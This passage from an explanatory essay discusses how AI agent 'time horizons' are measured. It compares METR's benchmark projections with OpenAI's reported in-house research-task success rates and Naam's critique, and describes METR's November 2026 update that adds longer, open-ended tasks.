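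A horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. METR's tasks, unlike most work, are self-contained and can be scored by a program. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. That puts their 50% horizon somewhere near two hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the agents reach 80% success at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long.

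Part of that gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who knows the project well could finish much sooner, so a one-hour task by METR's measure is smaller than a one-hour task for an OpenAI researcher. Naam cites an estimate that this difference is up to tenfold, which would still leave a more than threefold gap unexplained. The benchmark figure for recent models is also a projection, not a direct measurement. Even so, someone who wants to know what an agent can do in a particular workplace should time and score tasks from that workplace.

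METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The longer tasks extend the scale, but they are also the most expensive to time people on. If METR has to estimate more of the human times, a systematic error in those estimates could affect the longest horizons most.
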